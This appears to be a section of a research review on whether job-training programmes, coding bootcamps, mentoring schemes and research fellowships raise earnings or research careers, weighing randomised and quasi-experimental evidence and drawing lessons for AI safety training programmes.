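The drop in the estimated gain between years eight and ten could also be due to chance. Arnold Ventures points out that earnings vary more between people as they get older, which makes a late effect harder to measure. The published significance test for year ten implies a plausible range from a loss of about $3,600 to a gain of about $7,600, so the full $5,466 gain from year eight could have persisted.

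Either way, the offer added about $42,000 to the average person's earnings over the ten years, including the months in training when people earned less. The programme costs about $8,000 per participant in today's money.

Year Up's gain has lasted better. Arnold Ventures (2026) reports average earnings of $35,589 in the seventh year, against $27,338 in the control group. The gain grew from about $7,000 in the third year to $8,251 in the seventh, but fell from 41% to 30% of the control group's earnings because that group also earned more as its members grew older. Project QUEST's effect fell from 21% to 15% between the sixth and eleventh years.

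### More work or better work?

A programme can raise average earnings by getting more people into work or by getting the same people into better-paid work. Katz and colleagues used the WorkAdvance data to separate these two effects.

Over the second and third years, an offer raised average earnings by $1,965 a year, or 13%. It raised the number of quarters in which people had any earnings by only 0.25, from 5.03 out of a possible eight, which is 5%. If the extra quarters accounted for the whole gain, each of them would have had to pay

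(2 × $1,965) ÷ 0.25 ≈ $15,700

Control group members earned about $5,800 in quarters when they did any work. People just coming into work are unlikely to earn nearly three times as much as everyone else, so most of the gain must have gone to people who would have been working anyway. The later results support this, because by the fifth and sixth years WorkAdvance no longer had any effect on employment, yet earnings were still 11% to 12% higher.

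In several of the trials, earnings rose partly because participants worked longer hours, but more because their hourly pay increased. According to J-PAL, Year Up participants worked about 14% more hours a week than the control group and earned about 32% more per hour.

Katz and colleagues then looked at the kind of work people did. They matched each survey respondent's description of their current or latest job to a standard occupation, and looked up what Americans in that occupation earn on average. People with an offer were in occupations that paid $4,789 (19%) more a year. Their industries paid 11% more. Respondents who had not worked since the lottery counted as zero, so a small part of the rise comes from more people having worked.

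Most of this improvement came from moving people into the target industry. An offer raised the share of people working there from 21% to 45%. Within the industry, people with and without an offer generally worked in similarly paid occupations, and the same was true outside it.

Switching industry probably doesn't explain the whole earnings gain, though. If it did, dividing the gain in second-year earnings by the share of people the programme moved into the target industry would give the value of working there. The result is about $10,500 a year. But in the control group, people in the target industry earned only about $5,000 more than people outside it, and even that figure may be too high, because stronger candidates are more likely to get those jobs. WorkAdvance may therefore have also found people better employers within the industry, or taught them skills that raised their pay in other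 industries too. Errors in recording who worked in the industry could also explain some of the discrepancy.

People's occupations two years after the lottery also helped to predict their earnings in years four and five, even among people with the same second-year earnings. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that evaluators who can't wait five years should at least record what sort of job people have.

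### Why don't employers provide the training themselves?

A few months of training can raise someone's pay for years, but employers and workers may not buy it without outside help. Katz and colleagues think the main obstacle is that the skills are transferable. Suppose a firm pays for a technician to earn a networking certificate. A rival that values the certificate can hire her away and benefit from training it did not pay for. Firms therefore provide less training than would be best for the industry as a whole. The technician could pay for the course herself, but people on low wages often can't borrow the money or tell which course is worth taking.

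A sectoral programme can fill this gap because it can succeed whichever firm hires the trainee. At Per Scholas, the offer of a place raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54%. Katz and colleagues also cite a trial in Uganda, where vocational training that led to certified skills produced longer-lasting gains than training of the same length at a single firm.

A rival explanation is that good programmes spot shortages early. Per Scholas, for example, taught computer repair in the early 2000s and had moved to a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s. If this explanation is right, the gains should fade as other people train for the same jobs. Katz and colleagues favour the first explanation because the gains had lasted so long, though they could not rule out that the gains would fade later. The ten-year results from Per Scholas, which came after their paper, make the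 second explanation look stronger.

Certificates can't fully explain the earnings gains either, because Year Up puts little emphasis on them. Juras and Buron (2021), in *Summary and Insights from the Ten PACE and HPOG 1.0 Job Training Evaluations*, note that most of the extra college credentials among its participants were certificates for completing Year Up. The programme reduced the share of people who earned a two-year degree or higher. Its training concentrates on practical skills, which employers can observe during a six-month internship.

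Katz and colleagues think a second major reason is that the programmes help people past barriers that keep outsiders out of good jobs. More than three-quarters of the people in these trials were Black or Hispanic, and few had a degree. Employers in well-paid industries may never consider such candidates, even capable ones. Staff at a programme with a good reputation can vouch for them and make the introductions that other applicants get from friends or former classmates. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The trials show that people got into better industries, but either new skills or introductions would produce that result.

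### Which component matters most?

None of the four groups of trials can show why earnings rose, because each lottery offered the whole package or nothing. Nobody randomly assigned some trainees to get technical training without job placement, or placement without support, so any claim about what a single component contributes is an inference.

The nearest thing to a test was unplanned. Two of the WorkAdvance providers, Towards Employment in Ohio and Madison Strategies in Tulsa, at first tried to place about half their participants straight into jobs and train them later. Staff thought this worked badly and largely abandoned it. At both providers, the estimated effects were larger for participants who enrolled later, nearly all of whom trained first.

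Katz and colleagues take this as a hint that placement and support are not enough without training, but the evidence for it is weak. The differences between early and late groups were not statistically significant, and the providers did not choose at random who would train first or record who those people were. Both organisations were also new to sectoral training and may simply have got better at it.

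Screening alone can't have produced the measured effects, because the control group had passed the same screen. But it may have made the training work better by filling the class with people who could keep up, or made employers more willing to trust the graduates. The trials didn't test how people who failed the screen would have done. At Year Up, the gains were large even among participants with poor school grades or less commitment to training, so a somewhat looser screen might not have done much harm there.

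Researchers have begun to test the components of these programmes separately. WorkRise, an American research network, describes a project in which MDRC and Per Scholas set out to test the effect of adding career coaching for alumni, a form of support after hiring.

### One model, four results

The WorkAdvance average hides large differences between providers:

| Provider | Field | Most common job in the field, with average US pay | Working in the field (offered / not offered) | Earnings effect per year, years 2–3 |
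|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | Computer support specialist, $48,959 | 60% / 18% | +$4,877 (31%) |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | Personal care aide, $13,026 | 49% / 31% | +$1,532 (12%) |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transport, manufacturing | Truck driver, $30,464 | 44% / 21% | +$870 (6%) |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Environmental clean-up, pest control | Pest control worker, $27,193 | 21% / 10% | −$90 (−1%) |

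Only Per Scholas had a statistically significant effect over these two years, although Towards Employment and Madison Strategies had at least marginally significant gains in the second year alone.

The table also has a real example of how placement rates can mislead. Towards Employment placed 49% of its participants in the target field, compared with 44% at Madison Strategies. But many of Towards Employment's applicants would have gone into health care or manufacturing anyway, so it raised the share working in the field by only 18 percentage points, compared with 23 at Madison Strategies.

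J-PAL suggests that experience explains the providers' ranking, which fits three of them. Per Scholas had trained people for IT for years and knew the employers, while Towards Employment and Madison Strategies had to build their programmes and many of their contacts from scratch. But St. Nick's Alliance did worst despite a decade of experience in vocational training.

Pay in the target field fits the results at all four providers better. St. Nick's doubled the share of people working in its field, but the industries they worked in paid about the same as those its other applicants went into, so they gained little. Four providers are too few to separate the effect of the field from the effects of the staff, the city or the participants. However, in the sixth year, 41% of the people with an offer from St. Nick's earned at least $30,000, against 32% of its control group. That might be a real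 gain that came late, or chance in a sample of 479 people.

### The programmes that did not raise earnings

The US government's ten evaluations covered many more organisations. Nine were part of Pathways for Advancing Careers and Education (PACE), which ran a separate lottery for each programme. Officials had picked these programmes as promising examples of their kind. The tenth pooled 42 local programmes that trained people for health care with money from the Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG), and had a sample of about 13,800. Four PACE programmes also received HPOG money and appear in both PACE and the pooled evaluation.

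All ten programmes trained low-income adults for occupations in demand locally. They were based on the theory that people should train in steps. For example, someone might qualify as a nursing assistant, work for a while, and then return to train as a nurse.

After three years, nine of the ten evaluations found that more people had earned a credential, by 6 to 32 percentage points. Only Year Up had raised earnings, by $1,857 a quarter. The other nine estimates ranged from a loss of $404 a quarter to a gain of $404. Juras and Buron analysed all ten together to check whether some of the nine had modest effects that their samples were too small to detect. They concluded that the nine true effects were probably all close to zero and that the estimates differed by chance.

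Juras, Gardiner and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of 10 PACE and HPOG 1.0 Occupational Training Programs*, report that Year Up was still the only programme with higher earnings after six years. By then, three programmes had raised the share of people with a college credential that takes a year or more to earn. One of them was Carreras en Salud, a health care programme in Chicago. The *Career Pathways Long-term Outcomes Study* from ACF, the government agency that paid for the research, confirms that Carreras en Salud had no detectable effect on average earnings.

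One reason is that the control groups got much the same training, in many places in the same courses at the same colleges. Abt Global (2022), which evaluated the health grants, found that after six years, people with and without access to an HPOG programme had each spent about seven and a half months in training. Of those with access, 78% had a credential, compared with 70% of those without. The earlier trial of the Workforce Investment Act also compared two groups with similar training.

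Another reason is that the jobs paid badly. Many people qualified as nursing assistants, which can take as little as four weeks. In San Diego, one of the PACE sites, new nursing assistants typically earned $11 to $12 an hour, while the median wage in the control group was around $14. Someone who took the course and got the job could end up earning a lower wage than if they had never applied.

Most participants never reached the later, better-paid steps. Only 3% of the HPOG participants who finished a nursing assistant course had gone on to train as a practical or registered nurse within 15 months of the lottery. Juras and Buron think the grants may have contributed, because programmes were judged by how many people enrolled, and helping one person through a second course didn't raise that number.

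### What separates the successes from the failures?

Year Up differed from the other programmes in so many ways that we can't tell from its success alone what caused it. It admitted one applicant in six, while the HPOG programmes admitted about nine in ten on average. It paid stipends averaging $7,142 over the year. No other programme in the ten evaluations paid stipends, and the law behind the health grants forbade them. Year Up's participants were also young and had fewer obligations. Only 9% lived with children of their own, and 68% lived with their parents.

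Juras and Buron conjecture that employers' payments for interns drive much of the rest of Year Up's design. Companies will stop paying for interns who perform badly, so Year Up has to select trainees carefully, teach them what the companies need and keep them from dropping out. A grant-funded programme can survive while its graduates struggle. The argument is attractive, but it rests on one organisation. Per Scholas and Project QUEST also raised earnings, with no reported arrangement of this kind.

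Across all the trials, course length does not distinguish the programmes that succeeded from those that failed. The Milwaukee partnership's courses lasted two to eight weeks and raised second-year earnings by more than a quarter, while trainees in San Diego averaged six and a half months of training and had no detectable gain.

Generous support is not enough to raise earnings either. A Texas programme called VIDA paid up to $5,500 a year in tuition, required weekly counselling and pushed people to study full-time. It raised the share of participants who earned a longer college credential by 11 percentage points, the most of any programme that focused on longer courses, but had no detectable effect on earnings after six years. Some students took so long to finish that a gain may still appear, but by that point Project QUEST's students were clearly earning more than their control group.

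Two conditions fit the evidence best. The successful programmes gave people something they could not easily get elsewhere, and trained them for jobs that paid well by local standards. Per Scholas met both conditions. Many of the health care programmes met neither, and St. Nick's did not meet the pay condition. A programme for manufacturing workers in Illinois, which Katz and colleagues describe, also fits. It aimed at well-paid factory jobs, raised the share of people with a certificate by 55 percentage points, and raised second-year earnings by 28%. VIDA is harder to explain, since its students did get more education than the control group.

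An AI safety course can easily fail the first condition. When its materials are free online, as ARENA's are, the course mainly adds teaching, peers and introductions.

The second condition matters less to a programme that aims to bring people into a field, and some of the failures did better at that. Four of the five evaluations of HPOG-funded training found that more people were working in health care afterwards. Overall employment hardly changed, so most of these people had moved from other kinds of work. Congress wanted the grants to produce more health care workers as well as make trainees better off, and they made modest progress on the first goal.

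It is harder to tell whether people stayed in their new fields. MDRC asked WorkAdvance applicants about their field of work roughly two years after the lottery. Its later results come from earnings records, so a Per Scholas graduate who left IT for a well-paid job in sales would look like a success. Project QUEST's evaluators asked after six years and found that 43% of people offered a place worked in health care, compared with 31% of the control group.

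## Do coding bootcamps and short technical courses work?

Short technical courses can raise the share of people who work in technology jobs, by around 10 percentage points in the better trials. There is much less evidence that they raise employment overall. These courses resemble AI safety upskilling programmes more closely than a nursing course does, because they last weeks or months and many applicants already have a degree. Only a few have been tested by allocating places by lottery, and some of those lotteries went wrong.

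### Teaching beginners to code

The clearest test of an ordinary bootcamp took place in Buenos Aires and Bogotá in 2019. According to the trial's registration, Aramburu's *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (2020), a computer picked 402 of 803 eligible women for a place, and the other 401 formed the control group. The course taught basic programming in 170 hours over four months. It also included help with job applications and access to a job bank, and a scholarship paid most of the fee.

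About 70% of the women offered a place enrolled, and 85% of those finished. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Digital Tools for Women's Skills Development and Economic Empowerment* (2026), a review of trials in low- and middle-income countries, reports that the programme raised the share of women in technology jobs by 9.2 percentage points but lowered the share with any job by 9.8 points. These figures imply that, for every 100 women offered a place, about nine more worked in technology and 19 fewer worked in other fields.

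Most of the fall came from women who had disliked their jobs before the course and had since left the labour force. The review suggests that they were waiting for better jobs. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in a World Bank paper with the same title as the registration, measured outcomes shortly after the course, so they could not tell whether waiting led to better jobs. They found that participants had become better at coding, and that technology jobs tended to offer more flexible hours and more job satisfaction than other work.

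An earlier World Bank trial, in Medellín in 2016, shows how a lottery can go wrong. *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment* (Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues) describes a 12-week course for people aged 18 to 28 with no coding experience. The organisers gave applicants little time to decide and assigned some to sites far from home, and 140 people turned down a place. The organisers offered each of these places to someone from the control group. They then compared about 120 students with about 160 people who had not received an offer, and left out those who had refused.

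Excluding the people who refused reintroduced selection bias. Mulas and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have been more motivated or had more free time. They report no effect on overall employment and a possible effect on access to good technology jobs, but this comparison can't settle either point.

A Nigerian trial in the Innovations for Poverty Action review followed participants for longer. University graduates took 85 hours of classes in communication and computer skills over ten weeks, met recruiters at a job fair and sat a certification exam. Two years later they were 1.7 percentage points more likely to work in information technology, from a base of 6.4%. Their overall employment and earnings had not changed.

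The US Department of Labor tested two grant programmes that paid for training in high-tech occupations, TechHire and the Strengthening Working Families Initiative. Officials chose five of the 53 funded programmes for a randomised trial (*Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, 2025). Gasper, Baier and colleagues found that, after two years, the programmes had modestly increased the share of people who had completed training but had no effect on employment or earnings (*Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, 2023). The pandemic reduced employment in both the treatment and control groups but does not seem to explain the result.

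The programmes had trouble getting employers involved. *Training for High-Tech Jobs* (Tessler, Schaberg and colleagues, 2021) found that help with finding and getting jobs was not fully developed or well connected to the rest of the training. Gasper and colleagues suspect that earnings did not rise because of this and the small gain in training. Per Scholas also trains people for IT jobs and raised earnings for years, so the choice of field can't be the whole problem.

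### Mentors and portfolios in Poland

The two most encouraging trials tested programmes for people who already had some technical skill. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, Athey and Palikot (2022) worked with Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women into technology. Its mentoring programme pairs each participant with a senior woman in the industry for four months of weekly one-to-one sessions. Mentors give some technical feedback, but they said their main job was to introduce participants to hiring managers and teach them to use professional contacts.

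Mentors had always chosen whom to mentor, and Athey and Palikot wanted to keep that, so they asked each mentor to name two favourites and drew lots between the two. Nine of the 160 mentors refused because they didn't want to spend effort choosing someone they might not get. Twelve months after the programme, 61% of the mentored women had a technology job, against 46% of the control group, a difference of 15.3 percentage points.

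The researchers also followed the eligible applicants whom no mentor had picked. In the thirteenth month after people applied, the shares in technology jobs were 52% of the mentored women, 43% of the control group and 19% of the applicants nobody picked. (These figures are lower because they leave out women who gave only the year they started a job.) An evaluator without a lottery might well have compared the mentored women with the unpicked applicants:

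(52 − 19) = (52 − 43) + (43 − 19) = 9 + 24

Mentoring accounts for nine of the 33 points and selection for the other 24. A fellowship that compares its fellows with everyone it rejected could misjudge its effect by just as much.

Dare IT could never find enough mentors, so Athey and Palikot helped design a cheaper programme called Challenges. They first interviewed hiring managers at 12 technology firms, who said that female applicants often lacked practical experience and that generic online certificates did not impress them. Participants therefore built a portfolio by completing six assignments over 12 weeks. People in the industry wrote the assignments, which took about eight hours each and together produced a finished app design or a working web application. An expert reviewed some of the submissions, and everyone could revise their work. The programme ran entirely online and cost about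 $15 per participant.

Applicants had to state that they were already advanced users of the relevant design or programming tool. A lottery assigned 200 of them to the programme and 225 to a control group. Twelve months after the programme, 38% of participants had a technology job, compared with 27% of the control group, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. The participant group includes the 22% who never handed in an assignment.

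The true effect may be larger than the main estimate, which leaves out 17 women who won places but found technology jobs before the programme began and never took part. The control group probably included similar women, but nobody could identify and remove them. With the 17 included, the estimate rises to 17.1 points. Some women's LinkedIn profiles had disappeared or gone private by the end of the study. Athey and Palikot made the least favourable assumption about all of these women and still found an effect of 10.5 points.

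The mentoring result is a little less certain. Four women found technology jobs before the mentoring began, and their places went to the women they had been paired with in the lottery. Without those four pairs, the effect falls to 11.9 points and just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

Both trials also used LinkedIn profiles to measure job outcomes. The people who classified the jobs did not know who had been in which group, but mentoring encouraged women to use LinkedIn more, and the mentored women may have been quicker to list a new job there. That could make the effect look larger than it was.

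| Programme | Who took part | Effect on working in technology | Effect on having a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires and Bogotá bootcamp | Women who passed a basic computer task | +9.2 points | −9.8 points |
| Nigerian computer skills course | University graduates | +1.7 points | None detected |
| TechHire and Strengthening Working Families | Five US programmes | – | None detected |
| Dare IT mentoring | Women with technical skills | +15.3 points | +7.8 points, not significant |
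| Dare IT Challenges | Women with technical skills | +11.3 points | +7.2 points, not significant |

The Polish figures in the last column count only new jobs. About half of mentoring's effect came from women who would otherwise have taken a job outside technology. As with the health care grants, that matters less if the aim is to bring people into a field.

Women were not randomly assigned between mentoring and Challenges, so the gap between 15 and 11 points does not show that mentoring is better. It is more useful to compare who gained from each. Challenges raised technology employment by 28 points among women with less than five years of work experience and did nothing for those with more. Mentoring raised it by 20 points among the more experienced women and did nothing for the others. The groups are small and each figure is imprecise, but the contrast between the programmes is too large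 to put down to chance.

Athey and Palikot think a portfolio makes up for a thin CV, while women with longer careers mostly lack contacts in the new industry. Other results fit this explanation. Mentoring increased women's LinkedIn connections by about 53, or 23%, while Challenges did not. Mentoring also helped women in small towns by 26 points but women in Warsaw by only three, and it worked far better when the mentor was a manager. First-time mentors did about as well as experienced ones. If the same holds in AI safety, mentors help more by knowing who is hiring and having a reputation those people trust than by being good at mentoring.

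### Learning or signalling?

A course can help someone get a job by teaching them to do it, or by showing employers what they could already do, which economists call signalling. The difference may not matter to the participant, but it matters for a field that is short of skilled researchers, because only teaching adds to the supply of skill. Signalling can help employers find skilled people, but sometimes it just moves one candidate ahead of another who would have done the job equally well.

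Challenges seems to have worked mostly through signalling, because its participants already knew the tools. That would also explain why it was cheap. At $15 per participant, it cost about $130 for each additional woman in a technology job ($15 ÷ 0.113). The Nigerian course cost $606 per student, or about $36,000 for each additional person in information technology ($606 ÷ 0.017). The two countries and their job markets are very different, but even a large error in the $15 figure would leave a huge gap. Still, participants must have learned something from nearly 50 hours of practice with feedback, and Athey and Palikot say that neither of their programmes isolates a single mechanism.

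Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, ran a much larger experiment that comes closer to a pure test of signalling. It included more than 800,000 people who had completed technology or business courses on Coursera, an online learning platform. Most lived in developing countries and had no college degree. A randomly chosen group got reminders that their certificate was worth showing to employers and an easier way to share it online. Everyone had already finished a course, so the two groups should have been equally skilled.

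A year later, Athey and Palikot looked at about 40,000 LinkedIn profiles. The reminder had helped people find new jobs, especially those whose earlier record made them less employable. Many people ignore reminders, so they also estimated the effect on those who shared a certificate because of one. For this group, sharing the certificate more than doubled the chance of getting a new job related to it. The estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that the reminder worked only by getting people to share. The reminder might also have prompted some people to apply for more jobs or update the rest of their profile.

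This is compatible with the Polish hiring managers being unimpressed by online certificates, because a certificate helps most when someone has little else to show. An applicant to an AI safety fellowship who already has a machine-learning paper probably gains nothing from adding a certificate. Someone who has worked through ARENA's exercises alone at home may have the skills but no way to prove it, so a public project could help them a lot.

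Two other trials in the review by Innovations for Poverty Action help separate the effect of skills from the effect of access to employers. In South Africa, researchers added four hours of LinkedIn training, with some coaching and follow-up emails, to existing job-readiness courses. Participants learned to build a profile, ask for recommendations and make connections. Their employment rate rose by 7 percentage points, and the gain lasted at least a year. The training cost $48 per person, adjusted for local prices.

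In Nairobi, researchers gave some young people a ten-day course in digital skills and others the same course plus a guaranteed job referral. The American sectoral trials never tested training separately from job referrals in this way. The group that got both earned about 40% more than the comparison group. The group that got only the course did no better than the comparison group, or even worse, for the first two years, and its later recovery was mainly among men. The review describes no group that got a referral without the course, so the training may still have contributed to the higher earnings, but it achieved little for people who had to find an employer on their own.

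The course did teach the women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá to code, but someone with four months of training is still a beginner and has to find an employer willing to hire one.

### What England's Skills Bootcamps can show

England has put far more people through short technical courses than all of these trials combined, but there is much less evidence on whether its courses work. Its Skills Bootcamps last up to 16 weeks and guarantee eligible participants a job interview. According to FE Week's *Bootcamp job interviews treated as tick box exercise third year participants say*, 42,430 people started one in 2022–23. Of those, 65% finished and 37% had a positive outcome, such as a new job or an apprenticeship.

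The official figure for the first wave, in 2020–21, was higher. Chowen's *First look at skills bootcamp outcomes* reports that 54% of people who completed a course got a new or better job. The 2022–23 figure is lower because it is a share of everyone who started a course, including those who didn't finish. If nearly everyone with a positive outcome in 2022–23 had completed the course, about 57% of those who finished had a positive outcome. Training providers supplied the first-wave numbers, and some sent in incomplete data.

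None of these percentages has a comparison group. CFE Research's *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps 2022–23 (Wave 3) Completions and Outcomes Report* (2025) does include a survey of applicants who did not take a bootcamp, covering what training they had done instead and how they had fared. Like rejected applicants, these people had wanted a place. But they may not have attended because they had found a job, lost interest or failed to meet the entry requirements. Each of these reasons would bias the comparison, though not all in the same direction.

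This is weaker evidence than a lottery or an admission cutoff would give. The Department for Education expected data on the programme's impact only "in later years", and it announced another £132 million for the bootcamps in 2025–26. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Employment Data Lab Analysis* of bootcamps run by the charity Generation judged that an impact evaluation was not feasible and reported only what had happened to participants.

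### BloomTech's placement rates

BloomTech, which began as Lambda School, sold six- to nine-month online courses in web development and data science. Most students paid through an income-share agreement. They owed nothing up front, and once they had a related job paying more than $50,000 a year, they gave the school 17% of their income for 24 months, up to a total of $30,000. The school signed more than 11,000 of these agreements between 2017 and 2023.

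Until 2019, BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred, advertised that 86% of students were hired within six months, and after that they advertised at least 71%. According to the *Consent Order* (2024) from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the school privately reported a placement rate of around 50% to its investors, and only about 30% in the first half of 2021 for people who had graduated in 2020. Allred also boasted on Twitter that one cohort had a placement rate of 100%, but later admitted in a private message that the cohort was a single student.

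The order attributes the gap between the public and private figures to method, and describes the investors' figures as the more accurate. The choice of denominator (whom the school counts as a student who could have been placed) is enough to produce a gap of this size. In an invented class, 100 people enrol and 80 graduate. Fifty of the graduates tell the school that they are looking for work and answer its survey, and 43 of those have found a job. The school can report any of these rates:

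- 43 ÷ 50 = 86% of job-seeking graduates who replied
- 43 ÷ 80 = 54% of graduates
- 43 ÷ 100 = 43% of people who enrolled

Prospective students need the last figure because they can't know when they enrol whether they will graduate. An AI safety programme must also choose whom to count when some of its alumni don't answer a survey or have gone back to a degree.

BloomTech said its incentives would keep it honest, and promised in its marketing, "We don't get paid until you do." Juras and Buron made a similar argument about Year Up. But BloomTech often sold the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, so it got its money whether or not the students found work. The company had noted internally that it could profit by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them. BloomTech and Allred accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings,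 and the CFPB permanently banned the company from consumer lending.

### Results from a different job market

The successful trials took place when companies were keen to hire junior developers. Wages in Poland's technology sector were growing by about 9% a year around the time of the Dare IT experiments, in which women looked for work in 2022 and the first half of 2023. The Latin American bootcamp ran in 2019. AI coding tools can now do much of the routine web programming that these courses taught, so the same course might place fewer people in jobs today, even if it taught them just as well.

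Portfolios may have lost some of their value too. In 2022 a working web application was good evidence that an applicant could build one, but now someone with little skill can produce something similar in an afternoon with an AI model. An AI safety programme that copied Challenges would probably need participants to explain and defend their work to someone whose opinion employers trust. That would bring back some of the dependence on scarce experts that Challenges was meant to avoid.

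## Do fellowships and career programmes cause people to take up and continue research?

People who win a fellowship or an early research grant are more likely to keep pursuing a research career than similar people who just miss out. There is much less evidence that winning makes them better researchers. Most of the studies come from academic science, where funders keep records of rejected applicants, so economists and sociologists can follow both groups for a decade or more. Applicants to AI safety fellowships resemble these scientists more than they resemble most people in the job-training trials, because they are usually well educated and have other good options, and many had decided to do research before they applied.

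### Postdoctoral fellowships in biomedicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, gives fellowships to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. An applicant proposes a project and finds a senior scientist to supervise it. Outside reviewers score the proposal, and NIH staff then decide whom to fund.

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used a regression discontinuity to compare people just on either side of the funding line, drawing on applications from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. An ordinary regression produced a similar estimate.

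Most rejected applicants have other ways to keep doing research. They can take a postdoctoral job paid from a mentor's grant, apply to a foundation or try again the next year. The study therefore measured how much the fellowship adds compared with the next-best research post.

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, studied whether fellowship applicants stayed in NIH-funded research. They used NIH records up to 2015 to see which applicants from 1996 to 2008 had sought or won research grants at least four years after applying. They matched fellows with unfunded applicants who had similar scores and, in most versions of the analysis, had applied to the same NIH institute.

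| Four or more years after applying | Fellows | Unfunded applicants | Difference | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won an NIH research grant | 26.6% | 16.5% | +10.1 points | +4.0 to +6.3 |
| Won an R01 or equivalent, the main grant for running an independent laboratory | 20.4% | 12.2% | +8.2 points | +2.6 to +4.6 |
| Never applied for a research grant | 57.9% | 71.3% | −13.4 points | −7.3 to −9.8 |

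Matching removes roughly half of the fellows' lead in winning grants, so much of that lead came from selection. The fellowship had its largest effect on whether people applied for grants. NIH records can't show whether those who never applied had left research, because some will have joined a company or found funding elsewhere.

Heggeness and colleagues argue that regression discontinuity, the method Jacob and Lefgren used, is invalid for this award. NIH staff read the best-scoring applications and can pass over one in favour of another that better fits their institute's priorities. About one application in eight got a decision that did not match its rank.

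That objection is slightly overstated, because the method can handle exceptions as long as crossing the funding cutoff makes an award much more likely. The problem is more serious when staff discretion leaves no real cutoff and the researcher has to infer one from who got the money.

Matching has its own weakness. When staff choose between two applicants with the same score after reading both files, they may well choose the one with better prospects. Heggeness and colleagues think this bias is small because the applicants are so alike. But when they narrowed the sample to closely comparable people and matched on score alone, the gain in research grants fell to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The fellowship probably does keep some people in NIH-funded research, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

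### Rejected applicants who stop applying

The Dutch national research council has a stricter rule. It ranks the applicants for its early-career grant, worth €250,000, and funds everyone above a line and nobody below it. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. (The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of early success to bring more success, after a verse in the Gospel.)

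| | Just won | Just missed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near-misses. People one or two places apart elsewhere in the ranking showed no such difference, so it is unlikely that the winners were simply better.

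The near-misses fell behind partly because fewer of them applied for the mid-career grant. Only 40% did, and a quarter of those won it. If they had applied as often as the winners and kept the same success rate, about 15% of them would have won. Lower application rates account for about five points of the 16-point gap between the groups, or eight if the extra applicants had succeeded as often as the winners did. Most of the near-misses who did not apply were still working as academic researchers in the country and chose not to.

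The grant did not produce better research by any measure that Bol and colleagues checked. Winners and near-misses had similar numbers of publications and citations both before and after the competition. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of Russian grants in medicine, also found no increase in articles or citations compared with rejected applicants. Either the Dutch award itself impressed later reviewers, or the grant gave winners time to write a stronger second proposal.

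The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, has since repeated the analysis on a much larger dataset of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* reports that early winners were again more likely to win later, but the effect was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among people close to the funding line, 20% of those who won an early grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 18% of those who missed out. RoRI attributes the advantage mainly to winners applying more often and found little sign that reviewers favoured them. This counts against the idea that a famous award makes later reviewers favour the winner, at least outside the Netherlands.

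Both teams suggest telling applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came. Applicants who learn only that they were rejected can't tell whether they fell just below the line or far below it, and may sensibly decide not to spend another month on a proposal. Neither team tested this, so nobody knows how many people it would bring back. But it would cost an AI safety fellowship almost nothing, and it might bring back some of the newcomers who, in Roman's account of the pipeline, give up after one rejection.

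### Do near-misses improve, or do the weaker ones leave?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), a well-known study, seems to show that rejection helps some scientists. It examined applications for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005, comparing 561 junior scientists who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly lost. Before the decision, the groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures, including earlier publications, citations and years of experience.

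Narrowly missing out on an NIH grant made applicants 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH system for the next ten years, even though all of them had already spent years training and had applied to lead a project of their own.

The near-misses who stayed published as many papers as the winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were "hits", meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues link this to the idea that setbacks can make people stronger.

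But the same pattern can appear when rejection has made nobody stronger. Take two invented groups of 100 scientists who all publish equally often. In each group, 50 people write papers that become hits 20% of the time, and the other 50 manage 10%. The winners all stay, so their hit rate is 15%. Among the near-misses, 20 of the weaker scientists leave, and the hit rate of those who remain is

(50 × 20% + 30 × 10%) ÷ 80 = 16.25%

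Wang and colleagues tried to rule out this problem. They removed winners from the sample until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those with many papers and few hits to raise the hit rate of the remaining winners. The near-misses still outperformed them. The result also held when the sample included everyone still publishing, whether or not they had dealt with the NIH again. New collaborators, new institutions and changes of topic could not explain the gap. That left effort or determination, which the study could not measure.

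The removal test is a true worst case only if everyone who would carry on after losing would also have carried on after winning, which may not be so. Scientists who are denied a grant might reapply only when their work is going unusually well, while those who win one reapply for all sorts of reasons. The near-misses who reapply would then be an exceptional group, and removing the weakest winners would not produce a comparable group.

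RoRI thinks something like this happened in its data. Near-misses who reapplied after five years also had higher citation rates than winners who reapplied. When RoRI counted every near-miss, including those who never reapplied, the difference disappeared. There was also no difference after ten years, the period over which Wang and colleagues had found one.

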